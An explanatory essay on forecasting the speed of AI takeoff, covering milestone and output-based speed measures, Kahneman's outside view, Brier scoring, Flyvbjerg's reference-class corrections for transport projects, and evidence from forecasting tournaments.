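# Combining base rates and causal models in forecasts of AI takeoff

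## What a takeoff forecast predicts, and the two ways to make one

AI takeoff is the period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a version of this feedback loop that runs on software improvements alone, without waiting for new factories, and could outpace society's capacity to prepare. Estimates of how long takeoff would last range from a few months to well over a decade.

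Forecasters make these estimates in two ways. Some ask how often, and how fast, comparable changes happened before. Others model what drives AI research and calculate where it leads. The answers often differ, so a forecaster who takes both seriously needs a way to combine them.

### Speed and date

A date forecast predicts when a milestone will arrive. For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development. A takeoff speed forecast predicts how long AI will take to get from one milestone to another, or how fast it will progress between them, regardless of when that period begins. One person can expect takeoff to start in 2028 and last ten years, while another expects it to start in 2045 and last six months.

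Date and speed are still linked. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a strong relationship between takeoff speed and the difficulty of building human-level AI. If human-level AI is easy to build, the gap between it and weaker systems is smaller, and developers can close much of that gap by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Evidence that human-level AI will arrive sooner should therefore usually shorten the expected takeoff.

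Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that self-improvement does not begin at a single moment, and that people often mean different events by "timelines". A usable forecast therefore has to specify which events mark the start and end of takeoff.

### Three measures of speed

The most direct measure is the time between two capability milestones. Davidson counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the automation and could complete it within a year if they gave it priority. His simulations had a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a later starting point, measuring from human-level AI to superintelligence,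 meaning AI far beyond human ability. In AI Impacts' account of his scheme, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses other milestones, including the full automation of coding.

A forecaster's choice of milestones can change the probability of a fast takeoff even when their beliefs stay the same. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year when he counted tasks in the whole economy, but about 10% when he counted only tasks in AI research. He expects AI to automate AI research early, so research is already moving faster by the time AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

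Another measure is the pace of progress, which is the current speed of capability gains divided by the speed in a stated earlier period. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the pace at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at roughly twice its earlier rate. Interpreting that multiple requires knowing the earlier period, which sources describe differently. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, while Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives it as the preceding twelve months. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.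 Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

Faster AI progress counts as takeoff only to the extent that AI's own research work caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to imply that AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the historical one.

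By Cotra's arithmetic, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. Forecasters who quote the same number for "the speed-up from AI" can therefore disagree widely if they don't specify whether they mean overall progress, algorithmic progress or labour.

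The third measure is the doubling time of world output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval. Statisticians already measure output, which is an advantage, but as Davidson notes, capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks hold back their effect on output.

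Two forecasters can expect the same AI capabilities and still disagree about whether takeoff will be slow. Suppose both expect AI to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in five years. One thinks businesses will adopt AI steadily as it improves. If AI-driven output starts at 2 units in a world economy of 102 and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%, world output is about 114 after two years and 247 after six. It has more than doubled in four years without doubling in any single year, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. The other forecaster thinks regulation and cautious buyers will keep AI out of most workplaces until late, and that these barriers will then fall. If AI-driven output then grows tenfold a year from the same 2 units, world output goes from 102 to 123 in the first year and to 306 in the second. It more than doubles in that second year, after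 growing by only about a third in the preceding four, so this takeoff is not slow. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the more general point that AI may have little effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative.

### The curriculum committee

The distinction between the two ways of forecasting goes back to Israel in 1976, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking each member to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years.

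He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, to think of similar teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and he recalled the rest taking seven to ten years. When asked how the current team compared, he ranked it slightly below average. The members discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

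Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as the rest. He had known the other teams' record but had not connected it with the estimate he was making.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's way of estimating the inside view, a forecast made from the details of the case. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast made from a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform the forecast. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, or how the outcomes were spread. Here the class was other teams writing a curriculum from scratch, and the base rates were a 40% failure rate and seven to ten years for the teams that finished. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, which the forecaster adjusts for what is known about the case, and he and Tversky worked out a formula for the size of the adjustment.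 In their 1993 account, which *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reproduces, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo use the same record to estimate an even chance of failure, a modest increase from 40% because the team was a little below average.

The story illustrates the method but is very weak evidence for it. One man recalled the reference class from memory, without a list of projects, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance "surely a fluke". He argues more generally that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that an inside view is far from it.

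The committee's inside view was also weak, based on little more than a count of chapters and the time the first two had taken. A causal model is a more disciplined kind of inside view. It derives the outcome from stated causes, such as research labour, compute and the returns to research. In his simplest version, Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as AI able to do a fifth of them. That is four tenfold increases, so at one every two years takeoff lasts eight years. Simulating human investment in more detail lengthened the estimate to about twelve years, and letting AI automate part of the work then cut it to about five. Anyone who disputes the result can say which number is wrong, although some models have many parameters. The AI Futures Model has 33, while METR's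 simpler model has 8.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers compare forecasting methods by scoring them against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is (*p* − 1)² when it happens and *p*² when it does not, and the forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

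Suppose a member of Kahneman's team had given a 90% chance of finishing the draft within thirty months. The draft was not finished by then, so the score would be 0.81. Someone who relied on Fox's record and said 5% would have scored 0.0025. The rule also rewards honesty, because if an event has a true probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. But a single score is weak evidence about a method, since a reckless forecast sometimes turns out right, and it takes many resolved questions to separate skill from luck.

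### What counts as an outside view

As the term "outside view" spread among AI forecasters, it came to cover much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, distrusting claims that sound like science fiction, and starting from a low prior based only on intuition. He put one well-known model of AI timelines on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

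Reference classes had earned a good reputation in research on forecasting, and he complained that people were using it to lend authority to hunches. He recommended that forecasters drop both terms and say what they were actually doing.

Defenders of the wider usage replied that most items on the list are still forms of statistical reasoning, and that the forecasting research is relevant to statistical reasoning in general. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post found that the two lists reflect a real divide between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Another thought that misuse of a word was a poor reason to stop using it.

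The record of past building projects can show that reference classes improve cost estimates, but not that an expert survey or an extended trend line will improve forecasts about AI. The defenders have a point that these methods resemble one another, but each still needs its own evidence. It is therefore safer to use "outside view" only for a forecast from a reference class, and to call trends, surveys and intuitive priors by their own names. "Inside view" is also a broad term. It may mean an intuition, a plan or a causal model, so the failure of the curriculum team's plan is only weak evidence against a model of AI research.

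### Why takeoff is a hard case

Kokotajlo opens his post by arguing that the lack of past AI takeoffs weakens the outside view, since a long record of them is what would make it strong. He was responding to someone who had told him that, because no one has ever seen a takeoff, any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. He is right, but the missing record also hurts causal models, because no one has been able to run one on a completed takeoff and compute its Brier score.

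No AI takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters have to use looser comparisons, and few are available. The economist Robin Hanson has likened AI to the shifts to agriculture and then to industry, which gives a reference class of two cases. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected that the label "outside view" overstated the strength of that reasoning. A proper reference class needs more cases, and they need to be more similar to an AI takeoff.

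A deeper problem is that, if the argument for a fast takeoff is right, the past will stop being a guide. Humans did the research in every earlier case. If AI takes over that work and speeds up its own improvement, rates from those cases will be too low, and counting the cases can't refute the claim that they no longer apply. Flyvbjerg, who strongly advocates using reference classes for large construction projects, concedes in *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013) that they may miss unprecedented outcomes and that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Forecasters still have reason to consult history, because many inventors and investors have claimed that the old patterns no longer held, and how often they were right is itself a base rate.

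### The steps of a combined forecast

Flyvbjerg describes three steps for taking the outside view: identify a reference class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, establish the distribution of its outcomes, and place the new case in that distribution. A forecast that also uses a causal model needs more steps, and the first is to fix one measure of speed and its endpoints so that every method estimates the same quantity.

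1. Choose the reference classes, and write down why their members resemble AI takeoff, before working out what each class implies.
2. Derive a base rate from each class, as a probability or a spread of durations.
3. Build the causal model and run it over the plausible range of its inputs, so that it too yields a probability.
4. Set the weight of each method and give the reasons. Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who blend an outside and an inside view with weights chosen by intuition; a weight with a stated reason at least gives critics something to attack.
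5. Combine the probabilities by a stated formula.
6. Update when evidence arrives. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027, provided that no one deliberately slowed development.

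## Correcting a plan with the record of past projects

Once Seymour Fox had recalled how long other curriculum teams took, the committee had two very different estimates and no rule for combining them. Kahneman and Tversky published a formula for this in their 1979 paper *Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures*. The forecaster makes an estimate from the details of the case, then moves it part of the way towards the average of similar past cases. This adjustment, called shrinkage, is larger the less reliably such estimates have predicted outcomes. Transport planners later adopted a simpler correction, also based on past projects, and researchers have tested it on completed projects.

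### The five-step correction

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, set out the procedure for people who plan large construction works.

1. Choose a reference class of past projects.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes, including the median, the extremes and any clusters. Where records are patchy, an average and a measure of spread will do.
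3. Estimate intuitively where the new project falls in that distribution, using what is known about it.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict outcomes. The measure is the correlation between the two, written ρ, which here runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The forecaster's own past predictions are the best source. Without them, correlations from other forecasting tasks give a rough scale.
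5. Move the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class mean + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

In their example, rail projects in the class cost $7 billion on average, the planner's intuitive estimate is $4 billion, and ρ is 0.6. The formula keeps 60% of the $3 billion gap, or $1.8 billion, so the corrected estimate is 7 − 1.8 = $5.2 billion. If ρ were 0.3, it would be $6.1 billion. If ρ were 0, the planner would use the class average, and if it were 1, the planner would keep the original estimate.

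An estimate may be unusually low because the project really is cheap or because the planner missed something. When estimates predict outcomes poorly, oversights account for more of the gap between the estimate and the typical cost of past projects.

The forecaster should also widen the range around the estimate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the 1979 procedure as moving the forecaster's range towards the range of the class, just as it moves the best guess towards the class average. If costs and estimates both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation that remains after the correction is √(1 − ρ²) times that of the class. For ρ = 0.6 that is 0.8, a reduction of only a fifth. If costs in the rail class had a standard deviation of $2 billion, the planner's forecast of $5.2 billion would still have a standard deviation of $1.6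 billion.

### Unreliable estimates and biased ones

Estimates can correlate perfectly with outcomes and still all be too low. Suppose every planner's estimate were four-sevenths of the final cost. The correlation would be 1, so the formula would leave the $4 billion estimate unchanged, even though the railway would cost $7 billion.

The general regression formula avoids this. It compares the new estimate with the average of past estimates, and rescales the gap if estimates and outcomes differ in spread:

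corrected estimate = mean outcome + ρ × (spread of outcomes ÷ spread of estimates) × (estimate − mean estimate)

The five-step version is the special case in which estimates and outcomes have the same mean and spread. Step 3 is meant to ensure this by having the forecaster estimate where the project falls among past outcomes, but a budget added up from a list of parts is not that kind of estimate. Suppose budgets in the rail class had averaged $5 billion while costs averaged $7 billion. A $4 billion budget would then be only $1 billion below the average budget. With equal spreads and the same ρ, the corrected figure would be $6.4 billion instead of $5.2 billion.

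Planners' estimates tend to be biased. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished late. The RAND Corporation examined 44 chemical plants, including many built around new processes, and found that construction cost more than twice the initial estimates.

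Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute such errors to honest optimism, which persists where people seldom learn how their estimates turned out, and to deliberate understatement by people who need a project approved. Cities often compete for rail grants, while road agencies more often receive a block of money to divide. Cost overruns on rail have been about twice those on roads. In a study of 234 traffic forecasts, the stated causes of error included deliberate slanting for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail planners also get less practice, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

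### The uplift

Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasting corrects bias directly, without an intuitive estimate of where the project falls among past ones or a correlation to adjust that estimate. The forecaster collects completed projects, calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its budget, and ranks the overruns. The forecaster then raises the new project's budget by a percentage taken from that ranking, called an uplift. The percentage depends on how much risk of overrun the funder will accept.

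Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed road projects to work out how much UK planners should add to their cost estimates. Half of the projects had overrun their estimates by no more than about 15%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A funder who accepts a 50% risk of overrun therefore adds an uplift of 15%, and one who accepts only a 20% risk adds 32%. A motorway estimated at £100 million would get a budget of £115 million or £132 million. For rail, based on 46 projects, the uplifts were 40% and 57%. From August 2004, British local authorities that applied for transport funding had to use uplifts of this kind.

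One of Flyvbjerg's worked examples contains a mistake. He gives the budget for a £300 million metro, at a 20% risk of overrun, as £504 million. The uplift for that risk is 57%, which makes the budget £471 million. £504 million matches the 68% uplift for a 10% risk.

An uplift raises the cost estimates for two railways by the same percentage, so if one estimate was twice the other, its budget is still twice as large. That makes sense if planners judge relative costs well but set every figure too low. The five-step correction shrinks the gap between the two budgets, which makes sense if the difference between the estimates is partly noise. A forecast may need both corrections.

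### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts was in October 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism. The engineering firm Arup reviewed the case for the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts to the same base, which gave £357 million at a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million at a 20% risk. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts came from projects at approval and the tram was at a much earlier stage.

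The promoter's later plans show how optimism can return through the choice of reference class. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the planners in 2005 classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category that consisted of three road schemes in the review they relied on. This gave them a starting uplift of 44%. They cut it to 24%, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks, although they had not yet shown that any of this management worked.

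The final business case of December 2007 dropped the uplift. The planners relied instead on a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values for each listed risk and adds them up to get a range of total costs. On this basis they set aside 15% and said they were 90% confident that it would be enough. The rail data in the official guidance implied that this level of confidence required about 70%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recalculated the figures for the two phases together and found that the planners' allowance was £51.6 million, while the official method would produce £72.6 million. The planners had argued that their allowance was the larger of the two.

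The tram overran by 52% in real terms, which is well outside the planners' range but ordinary for a railway, falling between the 40% and 57% uplifts. This is only one project, and Flyvbjerg had supplied the data behind the official uplifts before the inquiry asked him to judge how the project had used them.

A larger reference class would also have changed Arup's conclusion about the second line. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) expanded the rail class from 46 projects to 355 and the road class from 172 to 977.

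| Accepted risk of overrun | Roads, 2004 | Roads, 2020 | Rail, 2004 | Rail, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 16% | 40% | 19% |
| 20% | 32% | 47% | 57% | 60% |

The median rail overrun in the larger class is half that in the smaller one. Applied to the tram line's £255 million, the new uplift for a 50% risk of overrun gives £303 million, less than the roughly £320 million that Arup had called optimistic. At a 20% risk, the new figure of £408 million is close to the old one. The smaller class was therefore reliable for large rail overruns but not for typical ones.

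### Tests against other methods

Comparisons with rival methods are more informative than single cases. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) uses real project data to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which updates a forecast as work proceeds.

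Earned value management uses a project's spending and progress so far to forecast its final cost. Suppose a project has a budget of £100 million, and half the work is complete at a cost of £60 million instead of the planned £50 million. If the rest goes to plan, the total will be £110 million. If the rest overruns at the same rate, it will be £120 million. The choice between these two formulas depends on how far the forecaster trusts recent performance as a guide to the remaining work.

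Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference classes gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. According to Oxford Global Projects, they used data from 56 construction projects, scored the methods by average percentage error, and tried four classes, ranging from a whole sector to projects by the same company. Projects by the same company gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Reference class forecasts were also the most stable, but necessarily so, because they stayed fixed during the project. Their accuracy is more impressive, because the earned value forecasts they were compared with could use progress reports.

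A year later the two researchers tested a blend. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2017), in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing*, added a parameter to the earned value formulas that controls how much recent performance counts. They tried several ways of setting it on 23 real projects:

- Setting it from similar past projects made time forecasts 13.9% more accurate than the best standard formula, and cost forecasts about 22% more accurate.
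- Using the best value for each project, which a forecaster could know only in hindsight, would have gained 14.8% for time and 25.1% for cost.
- Adjusting it during the project, from that project's own progress, made time forecasts no better than the best standard formula.

The past projects were useful because they showed how much weight to give new data from the current one. A single project apparently contained too little information to determine that weight. The sample was small, at 23 projects, so the exact gains may not hold elsewhere, but this is the most direct evidence from project management that combining the record of past projects with the current project's details works better than using the details alone.

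Other studies in Oxford Global Projects' review found similar results, with exceptions. Bordley (2014) took a reference class as the starting probability and updated it with a statistical model. On eight cases from car manufacturing, the combined forecast had smaller errors than either the reference class or the model alone. Bayram and Al-Jibouri fitted several methods to three-quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects and tested them on the rest. Reference classes did best for estimates made before the design stage, but regression and a type of neural network did better once designs existed.

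In a study of infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, Allahaim and colleagues grouped the causes of past overruns and built a regression model that predicted overruns from them. The model had smaller errors than both reference class forecasting and a fixed 10% contingency. Like reference class forecasting, it learned from past projects, but it also used information about why they had overrun.

Oxford Global Projects concludes that combining the approaches gives the best accuracy overall and that reference classes are most useful early on. The firm keeps the database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so it has an interest in the reputation of reference classes, but its review also reports the results that went against them.

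### Close matches and large samples

Ideally, a reference class would contain only projects nearly identical to the planned one, but each added requirement leaves fewer projects in the class. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) studied this trade-off in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, using 52 real projects and interviews with 76 project managers about what makes projects similar. As they matched projects on more properties, accuracy rose, but the classes became smaller and less reliable.

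*Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, by the same researchers, reports preliminary figures for the average improvement over the original forecasts, in percentage points.

| Properties matched | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

The gain peaks at five properties, but that exact number may be unreliable. Even if each property had only two levels, five properties would divide the 52 projects among 32 possible classes. Many of the classes must have been tiny, and Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too few for a proper forecast.

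The researchers also tried a larger correction that accounted for the spread of past errors. It made forecasts worse than the originals whatever the number of properties, by an average of 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. They suggest it overcorrected. A safety margin makes a budget more useful to a funder, but it also makes the budget a poor forecast of the most likely cost.

Statistical tests can help decide which cases belong together. Oxford Global Projects pooled bridges with tunnels because their overruns did not differ significantly. But such tests provide little evidence about whether a small group really differs from the rest. Six British bridges and tunnels had a median overrun of 51%, against 20% for the international class, yet the difference was not statistically significant. The firm recommended the international figures while acknowledging how few British cases it had.

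Another option, called similarity-based forecasting, is to keep many cases and give the closest ones more weight. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class led to better private-equity decisions than a few analogies familiar to the investor. In a second study, they compared similarity-based forecasting with existing methods using film revenues. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought it might improve on ordinary reference classes, but noted that nobody had yet proved it on infrastructure.

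### Models and experts in software

Formal methods have a weaker record in software projects, which are closer to AI research than railways are. Magne Jørgensen's *Forecasting of software development work effort* (2007) reviewed sixteen studies that compared experts' estimates with those of formal models. The experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. They tended to be more accurate when they knew something important that the model left out, or when the model wasn't adjusted to the organisation using it. Four of the studies also tried combining the two, which was about as accurate as the best single method.

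This is consistent with the construction results, since in both fields data from the right setting mattered more than whether a person or a formula made the forecast. Most of the formal models in software were equations relating effort to features such as program size, and an equation fitted at one firm can be inaccurate at another. In the construction studies, reference classes from the same company did best.

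Software overruns are also unusually distributed, with most of the 5,303 IT projects in the Oxford Global Projects data coming in on or under budget and a minority overrunning enormously. The median cost overrun was zero, but the mean was 42%, even after the firm removed the most extreme tenth of cases. A forecaster who used the mean as a typical result would therefore be wrong most of the time, but using the median alone would miss the main risk, which is a very large overrun.

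### Objections to the method

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), argue that Flyvbjerg's data do not establish optimism or deceit as the cause of overruns. Projects change in scope after the early estimates, so comparing those estimates with the final cost may mean comparing two different projects.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that overruns should be measured against the budget at the decision to build, because the decision-makers relied on that figure. They treat changes of scope as an immediate cause of overruns and planners' failure to allow for them as the underlying cause. Errors in cost estimates had stayed large and mostly in one direction for 70 years. Flyvbjerg had argued earlier that errors caused by poor data and models would average out near zero and shrink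 as methods improved.

The median overrun for roads and rail is above zero, as the average is, so the typical estimate was too low. In the IT projects, by contrast, a few disasters produced a high average overrun even though the typical estimate was sound. Someone setting a road budget needs to know only that the pattern of low estimates persists. A forecaster applying the correction to something new also needs to know what causes the pattern, because it will carry over only if the same cause is present.

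Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, argues from a case study that reference class forecasting can produce inaccurate estimates. This could happen, for example, if contractors use up a larger reserve simply because it exists. Flyvbjerg concedes that they may, and recommends tight contracts and cost control to prevent it. Such spending also makes the method harder to test, because a forecast may look accurate when the project has simply spent its whole reserve.

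### What carries over to takeoff

The shrinkage rule applies to any quantity with a usable reference class, including the length of takeoff. It doesn't assume that the forecaster is an optimist, because it moves the causal model's prediction toward the class average whether the model predicts a faster or a slower takeoff. ρ is hard to estimate because there is no completed takeoff to score forecasts against, so forecasters have to borrow a correlation from other kinds of forecast, as step 4 allows. A low value seems reasonable for a first attempt at predicting something unprecedented, though the project studies can't be used to estimate it.

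The uplift does not carry over to takeoff forecasts in the same way, because the record behind it comes from people estimating their own projects, often while seeking money for them. An outside forecaster of AI is not planning the work and may gain nothing from an early date, so the lateness of past projects is weak evidence that takeoff will take longer than forecasters expect. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect little bias where forecasters have no reason to mislead and get quick, clear feedback, as meteorologists do. Takeoff forecasters lack that feedback, so their errors may well be large, but this does not show whether their dates will be too early or too late. A company scheduling its own next model is more like the project planners, so there is stronger reason to expect delay.

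*The Outside View's Domain*, a satirical dialogue, mocks applying the outside view too broadly. Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato answers that research has shown that the outside view predicts better. That research concerned tasks such as software projects, and the outside view's success there does not make sleep a good reference class for death. Similarly, the overruns of 355 railways are evidence about railway budgets, not about AI takeoff. To set an uplift for takeoff, a forecaster would need past predictions of technological acceleration by people in a similar position, along with what happened.

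## How forecasting tournaments combine base rates with case details

Researchers have scored a large number of predictions about world politics, many of them about events that seem too unusual for statistics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting such predictions in the 1980s, and for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he gathered roughly 28,000 from 284 specialists. He typically asked them how likely something was to rise, fall or stay about the same. He then compared their answers with mechanical rules, including one that gave each outcome a probability equal to its past frequency and one that assumed the latest trend would continue. These rules matched or beat the experts, who were also no more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

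The experts had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and little feedback. Tetlock's next project tested how much training, rewards and feedback would improve people's forecasts, and whether people could then use their knowledge of a case to forecast more accurately than with the base rate alone.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament between five university-based teams. Each year it posed 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

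Most questions had short horizons, with a median of 81 days among the 481 analysed in *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). Forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time. The project calculated a Brier score for each day a forecast stood and averaged the daily scores, using the doubled scale on which a constant 50% scores 0.5. Because forecasters chose their own questions, the project then compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

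At the end of each season, the top 2% of forecasters became "superforecasters" and worked together in teams the following year. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the victory to this selection, along with training, teamwork and algorithms for combining forecasts. Mellers et al. (2014) found that training, teamwork and selection all improved calibration and resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't.

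The project assigned forecasters to training and teams at random, so differences in accuracy between those groups are good evidence that training and teamwork had an effect. But it selected superforecasters for their earlier accuracy, so their later results partly reflect abilities they already had.

### From a base rate to a forecast

The training took less than an hour. It covered ten principles by the final years, and the ones most relevant to combining base rates with case details form a short procedure:

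1. Find a reference class, which the project called a comparison class, and calculate the base rate.
2. Adjust it for the details of the case.
3. Average several estimates, from different methods, sources or people.
4. Update as evidence arrives, by an amount that depends on how informative it is.

For example, one question in a 2019 IARPA tournament was whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two of the answers. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which is a starting point for a base rate. Neither forecaster made the calculation below, which is an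 illustration.

The window lasts 103 days. Counting back from 20 June 2019, the five most recent periods of that length contained no such launch, while each of the four before them contained at least one. All nine periods together give a base rate of 4/9, or 44%. The last five alone give a rate of zero, but five periods are too few to justify a forecast that confident. Adding one imaginary period with a launch and one without raises the rate to 1/7, or 14%. The pause in launches might be a lasting policy or a temporary one, so the forecaster averages the 44% and 14% rates to get 29%.

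The forecaster then considers the details of the case. North Korea had tested a short-range missile in May, which might be a step back towards larger tests. But Kim was still pursuing personal diplomacy with Donald Trump, and a larger test could cause trouble with China. Suppose the forecaster finds the reasons for restraint slightly stronger and moves to 25%. If a second attempt, starting from Kim's incentives, gives 15% and a teammate says 20%, the average of the three estimates is 20%.

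Each quiet day leaves less time for a launch. If the risk is constant, the probability falls to 1 − 0.8^(68/103), or about 14%, by 25 July, when 68 days are left. That day North Korea tested two short-range missiles. If the forecaster thinks such tests are one and a half times as likely when a larger launch is coming as when it isn't, the odds rise by half, from about 0.16 to 0.24. The new forecast is 19%, and it falls again as more quiet days pass.

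North Korea did not launch a medium-range missile before the deadline, but it tested one two days later, on 2 October. On the doubled scale, a forecast of 20% scores 0.08 for each day it stands, while someone who said 60% because they were persuaded by the story about Kim's need for attention would score 0.72. If the launch had come just before the deadline, the 60% forecast would have scored better, with 0.32 against 1.28 for the 20% forecast.

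### Evidence that the training works

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% relative to the control group across the four years.

The evidence that base rates produced the gain is weaker. In the first year, the project also tested a module called scenario training, which taught people to question assumptions, identify causal drivers, and consider best and worst cases, but did not include base rates. Forecasters with this training beat the control group by 11%, and those who learned probabilistic reasoning, including base rates, beat it by 10%. With fewer than 120 people in each trained group, the difference is far too small to show which training worked better. The project merged the two modules in the second year, so the later results don't show the effect of each one.

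This is a serious gap in the tournaments' evidence for reference classes. Scenario training resembles the inside view, since it has forecasters consider what drives the outcome, and it worked just as well in the only direct comparison.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when forecasters ticked the box for comparison classes. Forecasts were less accurate when they ticked the box for post-mortems, meaning reviews of past successes and failures. But people mostly conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast, so the reviews probably didn't cause the poor scores. Using comparison classes may not have caused the better scores either.

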